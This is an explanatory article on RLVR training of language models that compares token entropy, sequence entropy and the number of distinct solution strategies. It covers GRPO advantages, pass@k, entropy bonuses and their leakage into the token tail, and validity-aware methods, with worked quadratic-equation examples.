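# Token entropy and the diversity of solution strategies in reinforcement learning for language models

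## What are token entropy and solution diversity?

The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the roots 2 and 3, and a language model can find them in several ways. It can apply the quadratic formula, write (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 and simplify line by line. It can apply the same formula and go straight to (5 ± 1)/2. It can also factor the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) and read off the roots. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use this example to separate differences of presentation from differences of substance. The two quadratic-formula solutions share a strategy, meaning the main idea by which a solution reaches its answer, and differ only in layout. Factoring is another strategy. (Papers also call a strategy an approach, a mode or a method.)

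Solution diversity here means strategy diversity, which is how many distinct strategies appear among a model's correct solutions to one problem and how evenly the solutions are spread across them. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Token entropy is the uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in the solutions it writes. Engineers who train models to reason watch token entropy as a sign of how widely a model is still exploring, and many intervene when it drops. Hu and colleagues object that the two quadratic-formula layouts can look diverse at the token level even though a reader would learn only one way to solve the equation from them.

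### One step of training

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples solutions to a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer, and an update makes solutions like the accepted ones more probable. In mathematics the check compares the answer with a known one; in programming it usually runs the code against tests. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only at the end. The policy is the model itself, treated as a probability distribution over what it writes next. All the randomness is in the policy, because appending a given token to a given text has only one possible result.

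Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that dominate current practice, scores each solution against the others for the same problem. Suppose the policy writes eight complete solutions, or rollouts, to the quadratic, and three of them end in the right roots. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

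- each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each incorrect rollout gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77

Every token in a rollout gets that number, called the advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens in the three correct rollouts and lowers it for tokens in the other five. Past a limit set by clipping, pushing a token's probability further in the same direction during an update no longer improves the training objective. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes no signal.

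This arithmetic doesn't depend on how a rollout got its answer. If two of the three correct rollouts used the quadratic formula and one factored, all three receive +1.29, so the update reinforces the formula twice and factoring once. The formula is then likely to appear even more often. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the correct solutions that were already most likely take a growing share of the probability.

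### Token entropy

At each position the policy gives every token j in its vocabulary a probability pⱼ. The entropy of that position is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

If the policy splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm). With 99% on one token and 1% on the other, the entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056 nats, about a twelfth as much. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

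The figure in a training log is an average of this quantity, first over the positions of each solution and then over problems:

H(π, D) = (1/|D|) Σₓ (1/|y|) Σₜ [ −Σⱼ π(j | x, y_<t) ln π(j | x, y_<t) ]

Here π is the policy, D is the set of problems, x is one problem, y is a solution of |y| tokens sampled from the policy, and y_<t is the tokens of y before position t. The average gives every position in a solution the same weight, whether the token there begins a factorisation or is a choice between "so" and "thus". When the average falls towards zero during training, researchers call this entropy collapse.

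### pass@k

Researchers measure what a model can do with multiple attempts using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@1, the accuracy on a single attempt, is p.

Since nobody knows p, evaluators sample n solutions, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

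pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain no correct solution. For the eight rollouts above, with three correct, pass@2 comes to 1 − 10/28 ≈ 0.64. Plugging the observed rate of 3/8 into the first formula would give about 0.61, and plug-in estimates of this kind run low on average; the subset count has no such bias. A benchmark score averages the result over problems. Since pass@k registers correct answers only, it bears on strategies indirectly.

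### Why entropy became the gauge of exploration

A reinforcement learner has to divide its effort between actions that have already earned reward and others that might earn more. A policy that has become certain of its actions no longer tries the others, so researchers have added entropy to training objectives since well before language models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the field regards slowing the decline of entropy as essential to most algorithms. Randomness changes play fairly directly in a board game, where each action is a move, but its link to new solution strategies is looser in a language model, where each action is a token.

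Entropy also takes very little compute to measure, because sampling already requires the full next-token distribution and recording its entropy adds only one sum per position. Counting strategies, by contrast, requires a person or model to read the solutions. When training a 7-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family to sort all eight rollouts for each problem by strategy.

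What gave entropy its present standing, though, was probably an empirical law. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without any measure to hold entropy up. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems climbed and then flattened. Averaged over the runs, the first 200 of 2,400 update steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the accuracy gained. One curve fitted the relation:

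R = −a exp(H) + b

R is validation accuracy, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. On this curve, accuracy rises as entropy falls, but each further drop in entropy yields a smaller gain. Reducing H from 0.693 to zero raises R by a, since exp(H) falls from 2 to 1, and the first half of that reduction produces about 59% of the gain. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the curve limits accuracy to b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. They attribute the fall in entropy to the tendency of likely tokens to also be well rewarded.

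If the ceiling is real, keeping entropy up seems to be the way to keep a model learning. But Cui and colleagues warn that their law, in which a model gains accuracy as it loses entropy, may not be universal, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. In one run, they adjusted an entropy term during training to keep entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest still rose, and ended higher than in the run whose entropy had collapsed. This shows that a model can gain accuracy without losing entropy, and is also some evidence that letting entropy collapse does harm.

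Studies do not show one consistent relationship between entropy and performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) contrasts work that tries to prevent entropy collapse with work that deliberately minimises entropy and still reports gains. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 77.2% for the best method in the comparison. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. The correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five of their mathematics benchmarks, ranging from 0.13 to 0.59. They also found that models with lower entropy gave less varied responses. This gives some reason to treat entropy as a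 sign of solution diversity, although responses can vary in wording as well as in strategy.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made narrowing a general concern. It compared models trained with RLVR to their base models, drawing up to 1,024 solutions per problem. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

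The same divergence appeared within a single training run. On 821 held-out competition problems, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions its base model could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

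Later work has qualified the finding in several ways. One objection is that a model given many attempts is more likely to reach the right answer by a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a version of pass@k that also requires correct reasoning, and finds that RLVR does promote correct reasoning by that measure. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found valid solutions from the base models even on hard problems, but they checked only a small number of questions.

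In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings are statistically sound. Four of the checkpoints that Yue and colleagues had used crossed visibly below their base models, but only one passed the test, narrowly, and none passed after correction for multiple comparisons. The limit on solution length also matters, because base models reach it more often. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with a generous limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models crossed below their base models, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. Where the loss was real, it came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model had converged on one wrong answer. These problems have a large effect when k is large. For example, if a problem's success rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.025.

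Chen and colleagues accept the decline but dispute what it implies. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the gains did not show in the total. Failing 256 times does not prove that the base model had no chance of solving a problem. When they restricted updates to problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On this account, much of the narrowing comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

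### From entropy to strategies

None of these experiments counts strategies. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) represents them explicitly in a mathematical model, where a policy is a set of weights on a fixed list of strategies. Training multiplies each weight by exp(τf), where τ is the amount of training and f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the quadratic formula starts with two-thirds of the weight and succeeds 90% of the time, while factoring starts with one-third and succeeds 60% of the time, the quadratic formula already has about 90% of the weight at τ = 5.

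Whether concentrating on one strategy hurts performance depends on how well each strategy does on each problem. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If one strategy does at least as well as the rest on every problem, the policy can concentrate on it without lowering the success rate on any problem. A model could then lose factoring as a strategy altogether without any fall in pass@k.

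Under certain assumptions, Liu also derives the law of Cui and colleagues, R = −a exp(H) + b, but H in Liu's derivation is the entropy of the distribution over strategies, whereas Cui and colleagues measured token entropy. If the two entropies rose and fell together, token entropy, which is easier to measure, could be used in place of strategy entropy, and engineers who keep token entropy from falling would also preserve the diversity of strategies.

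Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its next-token distribution, until its entropy matched the base model's. On one benchmark, this meant raising entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding randomness after training therefore did not restore what training had removed, but the test leaves open whether keeping entropy up during training would also preserve solution strategies.

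## How can token entropy be high when every solution uses the same strategy?

Two hypothetical policies always solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 correctly in 100 tokens. Policy A chooses between factoring and the quadratic formula with its first token, each with probability one half, and that token determines the other 99. Policy B always factors, but at 30 of its 100 positions it chooses between two equally likely tokens that don't affect the mathematics, such as "so" and "thus".

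Policy A makes one even two-way choice per solution, worth 0.693 nats, and policy B makes 30.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.007 | 0.208 |
| Sequence entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 20.8 |
| Possible texts | 2 | 2³⁰, about a billion |
| Strategies | 2 | 1 |

Across many solutions, policy A uses two methods and policy B uses only one. But policy B has higher token entropy, so an engineer who saw only the entropies would think that policy A had collapsed and policy B was still exploring.

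### Token entropy, sequence entropy and length

Sequence entropy, in the second row of the table, is the uncertainty of the distribution over whole solutions:

H(Y) = −Σ_y π(y) ln π(y)

Here Y is a complete solution to one fixed problem, and the sum runs over every possible text y. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Sequence entropy is therefore the expected total of the next-token entropies along a solution:

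H(Y) = E[h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T]

where hₜ is the entropy at position t and T is the number of tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, interpret exp(H(Y)) as the effective number of texts a model can write, which gives 2 for policy A and about a billion for policy B.

If every solution has T tokens, token entropy is sequence entropy divided by T, so it can change with solution length even when diversity stays the same. Suppose policy A learns to check its answer and adds 900 tokens, each with zero entropy. It still has two strategies and a sequence entropy of 0.693 nats, but its token entropy drops tenfold, to 0.0007 nats.

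When solutions differ in length, no fixed factor converts token entropy into sequence entropy, because token entropy divides each solution's total by its own length before averaging. If factoring takes 10 tokens and the formula takes 1,000, and the first token is still the only uncertain one, token entropy is (0.0693 + 0.0007)/2 = 0.035 nats. Multiplying by the mean length of 505 tokens gives 17.7 nats, about 25 times the true sequence entropy.

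This matters in practice because language models often become more certain as they write. Yang and colleagues found that the effective number of next tokens tended to decline as an output went on in the Llama models they studied. A model that learns to write longer solutions may therefore add mostly low-entropy positions, so its token entropy can fall even if it is no more certain at any given position than before. Summing the entropies along each sampled solution, instead of averaging them, avoids this problem and gives an unbiased estimate of sequence entropy. But sequence entropy still includes variation in wording, so policy B's is also 30 times policy A's.

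### Splitting sequence entropy into its parts

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates sequence entropy into parts that have different implications for training. The derivation applies one rule three times. Let G be any label that the text determines completely, so that H(G | Y) = 0. The joint entropy of text and label can be expanded in two ways:

H(Y) + H(G | Y) = H(G) + H(Y | G)

The second term on the left is zero, so H(Y) = H(G) + H(Y | G). Uncertainty about the text equals uncertainty about its label plus the average uncertainty that remains given the label.

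Start with the reward R, which is 1 if the automatic check accepts the final answer and 0 if not. If the policy succeeds with probability p, then

H(Y) = h(p) + p·H(Y | R = 1) + (1 − p)·H(Y | R = 0)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty about success itself. It peaks at p = 1/2 and has the same value at 10% as at 90%, so it falls when a policy becomes sure to fail as well as when it becomes sure to succeed.

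A right answer can also come from invalid reasoning, as when a solver makes two algebra errors that cancel. Let V be 1 for valid reasoning and 0 otherwise, and let v be the valid share of accepted solutions. The same rule gives

H(Y | R = 1) = h(v) + v·H(Y | R = 1, V = 1) + (1 − v)·H(Y | R = 1, V = 0)

Finally, label each correct and valid solution with its strategy Z. Within that group,

H(Y | R = 1, V = 1) = H(Z) + H(Y | Z)

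Substituting each line into the one before it produces six terms that add up exactly to the sequence entropy:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| h(p) | uncertainty about success |
| (1 − p)·H(Y \| R = 0) | spread among failures |
| p·h(v) | uncertainty about whether an accepted solution is valid |
| p(1 − v)·H(Y \| R = 1, V = 0) | spread among solutions with a right answer and invalid reasoning |
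| pv·H(Z) | spread among correct strategies |
| pv·H(Y \| Z) | spread of wordings within a strategy |

Policies A and B always succeed by valid reasoning, so only the last two terms can be nonzero. Policy A's 0.69 nats are all in the strategy term, and policy B's 20.8 nats are all in the wording term.

Token entropy splits more simply by outcome: it equals p times the average token entropy of correct solutions plus (1 − p) times that of incorrect ones. There is no h(p) term because token entropy is an average of local quantities. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found in its experiments that incorrect solutions generally had higher token entropy, so a policy can lower its token entropy just by succeeding more often. If correct solutions average 0.2 nats and incorrect ones 0.4, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers token entropy from 0.30 to 0.22 nats, even if the policy writes both kinds of solution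 the same way as before.

The equation holds for any rule that assigns each solution to one group, even a useless rule such as grouping by first letter, so the strategy term measures strategy diversity only as well as the labels identify strategies. If the labeller is inconsistent, the equation needs a correction of −H(Z | Y). For example, if every solution uses the same strategy but the labeller tosses a coin to choose between two names for it, H(Z) is 0.69 nats instead of zero.

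Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy by how solutions respond to training rather than by how a reader would classify them. They group two solutions together if a training update that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if both respond alike to updates on the remaining solutions. They compared this definition with solution methods labelled by a language model, using correct MATH-500 solutions from a different, 7-billion-parameter model. Pairs of solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than pairs with different methods. This is some evidence that the strategies a reader would recognise also correspond to groups of solutions that training reinforces together.

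### The effective number of strategies

H(Z) is easier to interpret after exponentiation. The effective number of strategies is

N = exp(H(Z))

where Z ranges over the strategies of correct and valid solutions. It equals n when n strategies are equally common and is lower when some dominate. Three correct rollouts to the quadratic, two using the formula and one factoring, give shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so H(Z) = 0.637 and N = 1.89. If training moves the shares to 90% and 10%, N falls to 1.38.

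Strategy retention compares the policy at step t of training with the policy before training:

retention = Nₜ / N₀

In this case the ratio is 1.38/1.89, or 73%. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* recommends that researchers set a threshold in advance for calling this kind of decline a partial collapse. The measure reflects how concentrated the probability is, not whether any strategy has disappeared, since a language model generally gives every text at least a tiny probability.

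Retention compares the numbers of strategies, regardless of which strategies they are. A policy that replaces factoring and the quadratic formula with two new methods, used equally often, would score 100% or more. Retention is also undefined on problems that the initial policy never solves, which excludes the hardest problems.

### Which falls in entropy do harm?

Take a policy that solves a problem half the time, always by valid reasoning when it succeeds. Its failures spread evenly over 2²⁰ texts, about a million. Its correct solutions divide equally between two strategies, and each strategy has 1,024 equally likely wordings. The decomposition gives a sequence entropy of 0.69 + 0.5 × 13.86 + 0.5 × (0.69 + 6.93) = 11.44 nats. Now change one thing at a time, with a combined change in the last row:

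| Change | Sequence entropy (nats) | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.44 | 2 |
| Success rate rises to 90% | 8.57 | 2 |
| Wordings per strategy fall to 16 | 9.36 | 2 |
| One strategy disappears | 11.09 | 1 |
| One strategy disappears and the other gains two free word choices | 11.78 | 1 |

The largest fall in entropy comes from the higher success rate, which is the goal of training. Standardised wording does not affect the diversity of strategies. Losing half the strategies lowers entropy by only 0.35 nats, which two extra choices between synonyms more than offset.

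The harmful change is small because the strategy term grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. Huang and colleagues note that going from m strategies to one removes about ln m nats. They asked a language model to list distinct methods for 1,000 mathematics problems, and the lowest count for any problem was four. Losing three of four equally common strategies removes at most 1.39 nats, as much as two evenly split choices between two synonyms. Over a 1,000-token solution, that is 0.0014 nats per token, which would be very hard to see in a training log.

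Real training seems to combine these changes. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a maze-solving model trained on worked solutions with the same model after further RLVR. RLVR raised the success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%, partly because the model tried fewer moves into walls. With illegal moves blocked for both models, the original solved 62.6% of the mazes and the RLVR model only 39.2%. If RLVR had only taught the model to avoid walls, the two should have scored about the same in this test. The gap suggests that RLVR had also taken probability away from legal routes to the goal.

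In mathematics, they measured how evenly a model divides its preference between two possible next steps. Some pairs of steps differed in meaning, and others differed only in phrasing. In all four model families, the RLVR version had more lopsided preferences between steps with different meanings than a version trained on worked solutions. Preferences between phrasings also became more lopsided, though not significantly in one family, and the change was smaller than the change for meanings in three of the four. So standardised wording does not fully explain the fall in entropy. But this is only indirect evidence about the strategy term, because two different next steps can belong to the same strategy.

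### Counting only correct solutions

If so much entropy comes from failures, one remedy is to count only the entropy among solutions that pass the check, as Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity*. A long solution is wrong if any essential step is wrong, so incorrect texts vastly outnumber correct ones. Token entropy can't separate the two, because correctness is a property of the whole solution. Sequence entropy rises with variety among wrong solutions just as it does with variety among right ones. Training a policy to raise either kind of entropy could therefore just increase the variety of its wrong solutions.

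If an idealised policy can represent any distribution over texts and maximises expected reward plus β times sequence entropy, it makes each correct text exp(1/β) times as likely as each incorrect one. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If there were a million incorrect texts for every correct one, the incorrect texts would together have about 98% of the probability.

Trained models can stay far from this optimum. In the same paper, adding a standard entropy bonus of weight 0.001 to GRPO did not cause a large increase in errors. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% with the bonus and 48.4% without it, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.2% with it and 58.9% without it.

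The proposed replacement is effective entropy, which has the formula of sequence entropy but sums over correct texts only:

H_eff = −Σ_{y correct} π(y) ln π(y)

Fu and colleagues add this quantity to the GRPO objective and call the method Validity-aware Entropy Policy Optimization (VEPO). Each correct rollout then gets an extra push proportional to −(1 + ln π(y)), so less likely correct rollouts get a larger push. A correct rollout with ln π(y) = −100 gets a push of 99 units, and one with −50 gets 49. Incorrect rollouts get no extra push.

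Does effective entropy measure strategy diversity? Each correct text's probability is p times its share among the correct texts, and substituting this into the definition gives

H_eff = −p ln p + p·H(Y | R = 1)

H(Y | R = 1) excludes the variation among failures, as intended, but it still includes variation in strategy and wording, as well as accepted solutions with invalid reasoning. In a blinded audit, Fu and colleagues judged about 93% of accepted solutions to be logically sound, so invalid reasoning is not negligible. Variation in wording is the bigger problem. Policies A and B never fail, so their effective entropies equal their sequence entropies, 0.69 and 20.8 nats. B still scores 30 times higher than A, even though it uses only one strategy.

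Effective entropy also depends on the success rate. In the worked example above, raising success from 50% to 90% increases effective entropy from 4.2 to 7.0 nats, although the correct solutions are no more varied than before. Fu and colleagues report that late in a 7-billion-parameter run with a method called advantage reweighting, token entropy surged while accuracy stalled or declined, and effective entropy stayed below that of the run with a standard entropy bonus. They conclude that the extra randomness went into wrong solutions. They may well be right, but a less accurate model would have lower effective entropy even if its correct solutions were equally varied.

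Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, had already removed the dependence on success rate by using each correct text's share of the total probability of correct texts. They prove that the RLVR objective does not depend on these shares, whereas their method favours equal ones. Similarly, for β up to 1, a policy that maximises expected reward plus β times effective entropy gives every correct text the same probability and every incorrect text zero probability.

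A policy that gives every correct text the same probability can still use one strategy almost every time. Suppose a solution by the quadratic formula involves 30 independent choices between two wordings, and a solution by factoring involves 20. The formula then has 1,024 times as many correct texts, so the policy uses it 99.9% of the time, and its effective number of strategies is 1.01. In their analysis of how collapse happens, Lochab and colleagues let each "solution" stand for a whole cluster of responses that share a strategy, and giving these clusters equal probability would maximise strategy diversity. But when the method acts on individual responses, a strategy with more wordings gets a larger total share.

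VEPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO when Fu and colleagues trained the same two model sizes and sampled 32 solutions per problem. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 48.4% with GRPO to 50.6% with VEPO for the smaller model, and from 58.9% to 61.1% for the larger. Pass@32 rose from 70.1% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 77.2% to 78.5% for the larger. Both measures were higher with VEPO in all three pairs of runs that shared a random seed.

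The researchers also counted strategies on the 441 of 500 MATH500 problems for which both 7-billion-parameter models produced at least eight correct solutions. They compared exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model, so that higher accuracy could not inflate the count. They grouped the solutions by embedding, a vector that a neural network assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors. The average number of groups per problem was 2.31 for GRPO and 2.68 for VEPO, and the effective number of strategies was 1.97 for GRPO and 2.24 for VEPO. When they matched solutions by length, the difference in groups fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

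A measure that mixes strategy with wording can still favour rare strategies, because a text that uses a rare strategy is less likely than an otherwise similar text that uses a common one. The effect on any one solution is small, though. If one strategy is nine times as common as another and both allow equally varied wording, the log-probability ln π(y) differs by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 between their solutions. When ln π(y) is near −500, that difference changes the extra push by less than half a percent. Ordinary differences in length and phrasing can change it by much more.

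Part of VEPO's accuracy gain came from giving correct solutions more weight. A control version that gave every correct rollout the same extra weight, however rare its text, averaged 49.2% and 59.9%, achieving between a third and a half of VEPO's improvement over GRPO. The strategy count covered only VEPO and GRPO, not this control or the standard entropy bonus, so it is unclear whether VEPO's additional strategies came from favouring rare texts, from the extra weight on correct solutions, or from keeping entropy higher in general.

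## Why can an entropy bonus add randomness without new strategies?

The most direct remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards uncertainty about the next token:

J(θ) = J_GRPO(θ) + β·H(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, J_GRPO is the ordinary objective, H is the token entropy of the sampled rollouts, and β, often 0.001, sets the strength of the bonus. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, notes that entropy bonuses have worked well in robotics and games. There is also a theoretical case for them. Shen proves that for an idealised policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, the gradient of expected reward is at most twice the sequence entropy, so the policy stops learning once its entropy reaches zero.

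In language models the bonus has done much less, and its mathematics suggests why. A model gives each token k a score zₖ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating the entropy at one position with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(ln pₖ + H)

The bonus therefore raises the logit of any token whose probability is below exp(−H) and lowers the logit of any token above that level. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats and the gradients for their logits are −0.198 and +0.198. The formula depends only on the probabilities, so these gradients are the same whether the two tokens are "so" and "thus" or the first words of a solution by the quadratic formula and a solution by factoring.

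This is the local gradient, which covers only the distribution at a position the policy has already reached. The full gradient of sequence entropy, which Shen derives, also credits each token according to how improbable the text after it is, so it favours tokens that lead to varied continuations. Common implementations omit this credit for later text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, write the usual bonus as a sum of local gradients.

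### Where randomness costs least

Suppose a policy could set its distribution at one position freely. Let Q(a) be the value of choosing token a, and maximise

Σₐ p(a)Q(a) + βH

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives Q(a) − β(ln p(a) + 1) = μ, where μ is the same constant for every token. Solving for p(a),

p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β)

In the full maximum-entropy objective, Q(a) is the expected reward after token a plus β times the entropy of the rest of the solution. With the local gradient, the same exponential rule holds where reward and bonus balance, but Q(a) is only the expected reward.

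At β = 0.01, two synonyms that lead to equal rewards each get 50% of the probability. If the token instead decides between a strategy that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, with equal entropy afterwards, the weaker strategy gets exp(−0.3/0.01) = e⁻³⁰ times the probability of the stronger, or about one part in ten trillion. Even if the gap is one percentage point, the weaker strategy gets only 27%. At β = 0.001, the same one-point gap reduces its share to 0.005%.

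An even split between two options always adds 0.693 nats of entropy, which adds 0.0069 to the objective when β = 0.01. Splitting between synonyms does not change the success rate, so the bonus raises the objective. Splitting evenly between these two strategies would lower the success rate from 90% to 75%, a loss of 0.15, which is more than twenty times the bonus.

So a bonus can preserve strategies, but only those that succeed almost equally often. If factoring and the quadratic formula both always succeed, the local rule favours an even split between them. The full objective might favour one over the other because it also includes later entropy, some of which comes from variation in wording. An extra 30 nats of entropy from wording, equivalent to about 43 choices between two equally likely synonyms, would offset the 30-point difference in success above.

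These results describe an optimum that training may never approach. The derivation also treats success rates as fixed, although the weaker strategy might improve with practice, and it ignores GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation, which would further sharpen the preference for the stronger strategy. These simplifications don't change the qualitative conclusion that the objective gains most from randomness that doesn't affect the answer.

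### Leakage into the vocabulary

An entropy bonus can also raise entropy without adding new strategies or synonyms. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, of which only a few make sense at most positions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that a bonus moves probability into the long tail of tokens that don't make sense.

Spreading a small amount of probability over the many unlikely tokens in the tail raises entropy more than giving the same amount to one alternative. If a policy is certain of one token and then spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 150,000 others, its entropy rises to about 0.175 nats. To get the same increase from a single other token, it would have to give that token about 4.2%. Each tail token stays extremely unlikely, but the chance of sampling at least one grows with the length of the solution. If the tail has total probability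 ε at every step, the chance that a solution of T tokens contains no tail tokens is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.1%, that is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.03% for 8,192.

Only some stray tokens ruin a solution, and reward should make those less likely. The exponential rule shows when its effect is too weak. Suppose the sensible token leads to success with probability p and every tail token leads to certain failure. The tail then has 150,000 × exp(−p/β) times the weight of the sensible token. At β = 0.01, the two are equal when p = 0.01 × ln 150,000 ≈ 0.12. The tail would take 99.9% of the probability on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, but practically none on one that it solves half the time. GRPO's rescaling amplifies rare successes and lowers the value of p at which the two are equal to about 1.4%, but the tail still takes over most easily on the hardest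 problems, where exploration would be most useful.

An entropy bonus can raise the probability of the whole tail at once, because a neural network doesn't adjust its logits one at a time. Shrinking all of them by the same factor flattens the distribution. This can happen even though the local gradient contains the factor pₖ and so gives each tail token in the 1% example a push of only about one millionth.

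### Tests of the bonus

Huang and colleagues looked for leakage by varying the maximum solution length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives, on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. At short limits, 512 tokens for mathematics and 32 for Countdown, bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 raised accuracy. Once the limit for mathematics reached 4,096 tokens, every bonus they tried lowered accuracy. On Countdown, a bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to zero, at 512.

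This fits the leakage account if the account is amended to say that the harm presumably came through training, where the model sampled its rollouts from the full distribution. Leaked probability can hardly have spoiled the test solutions directly, because at test time Huang and colleagues sampled only from the tokens that made up the top 70% of probability at each position, which excludes a thin tail.

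In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus coefficient of β = 0.005 until its entropy exploded at step 40, then compared it with the original model on a question from AIME 2024. In the original, a few meaningful first tokens held nearly all the probability. After training, the first-token distribution was close to uniform, and meaningless tokens ranked near the top. The solutions became mostly meaningless strings, with high entropy at almost every position.

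That bonus was deliberately too strong, so the example illustrates a failure but doesn't measure how common it is. Still, the usable range seems narrow. In the same setup, β = 0.001 had little effect on entropy and the policy still converged early. Jin and colleagues found that 0.001 lessened the entropy collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. A bonus can also work for a while and then fail. Shen saw entropy hold steady for about 200 steps before it began to fluctuate wildly, and Cheng and colleagues saw a sudden spike after step 1,500. This may be partly because nothing counteracts the bonus on problems where all rollouts succeed or all fail.

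Moderate bonuses make solutions more varied by at least one measure. In Jin and colleagues' runs with β between −0.001 and 0.002, the share of distinct word sequences in the solutions followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But new wording can raise that share even when the strategies stay the same.

### Restricted, adaptive and advantage-based terms

Several groups concluded that the bonus should be applied more selectively. Huang and colleagues compute entropy only within a "trust region" of plausible tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Depending on the version, the region is either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. On Countdown, raising the 99% threshold to 99.9% lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, as one would expect if the extra tokens were mostly noise.

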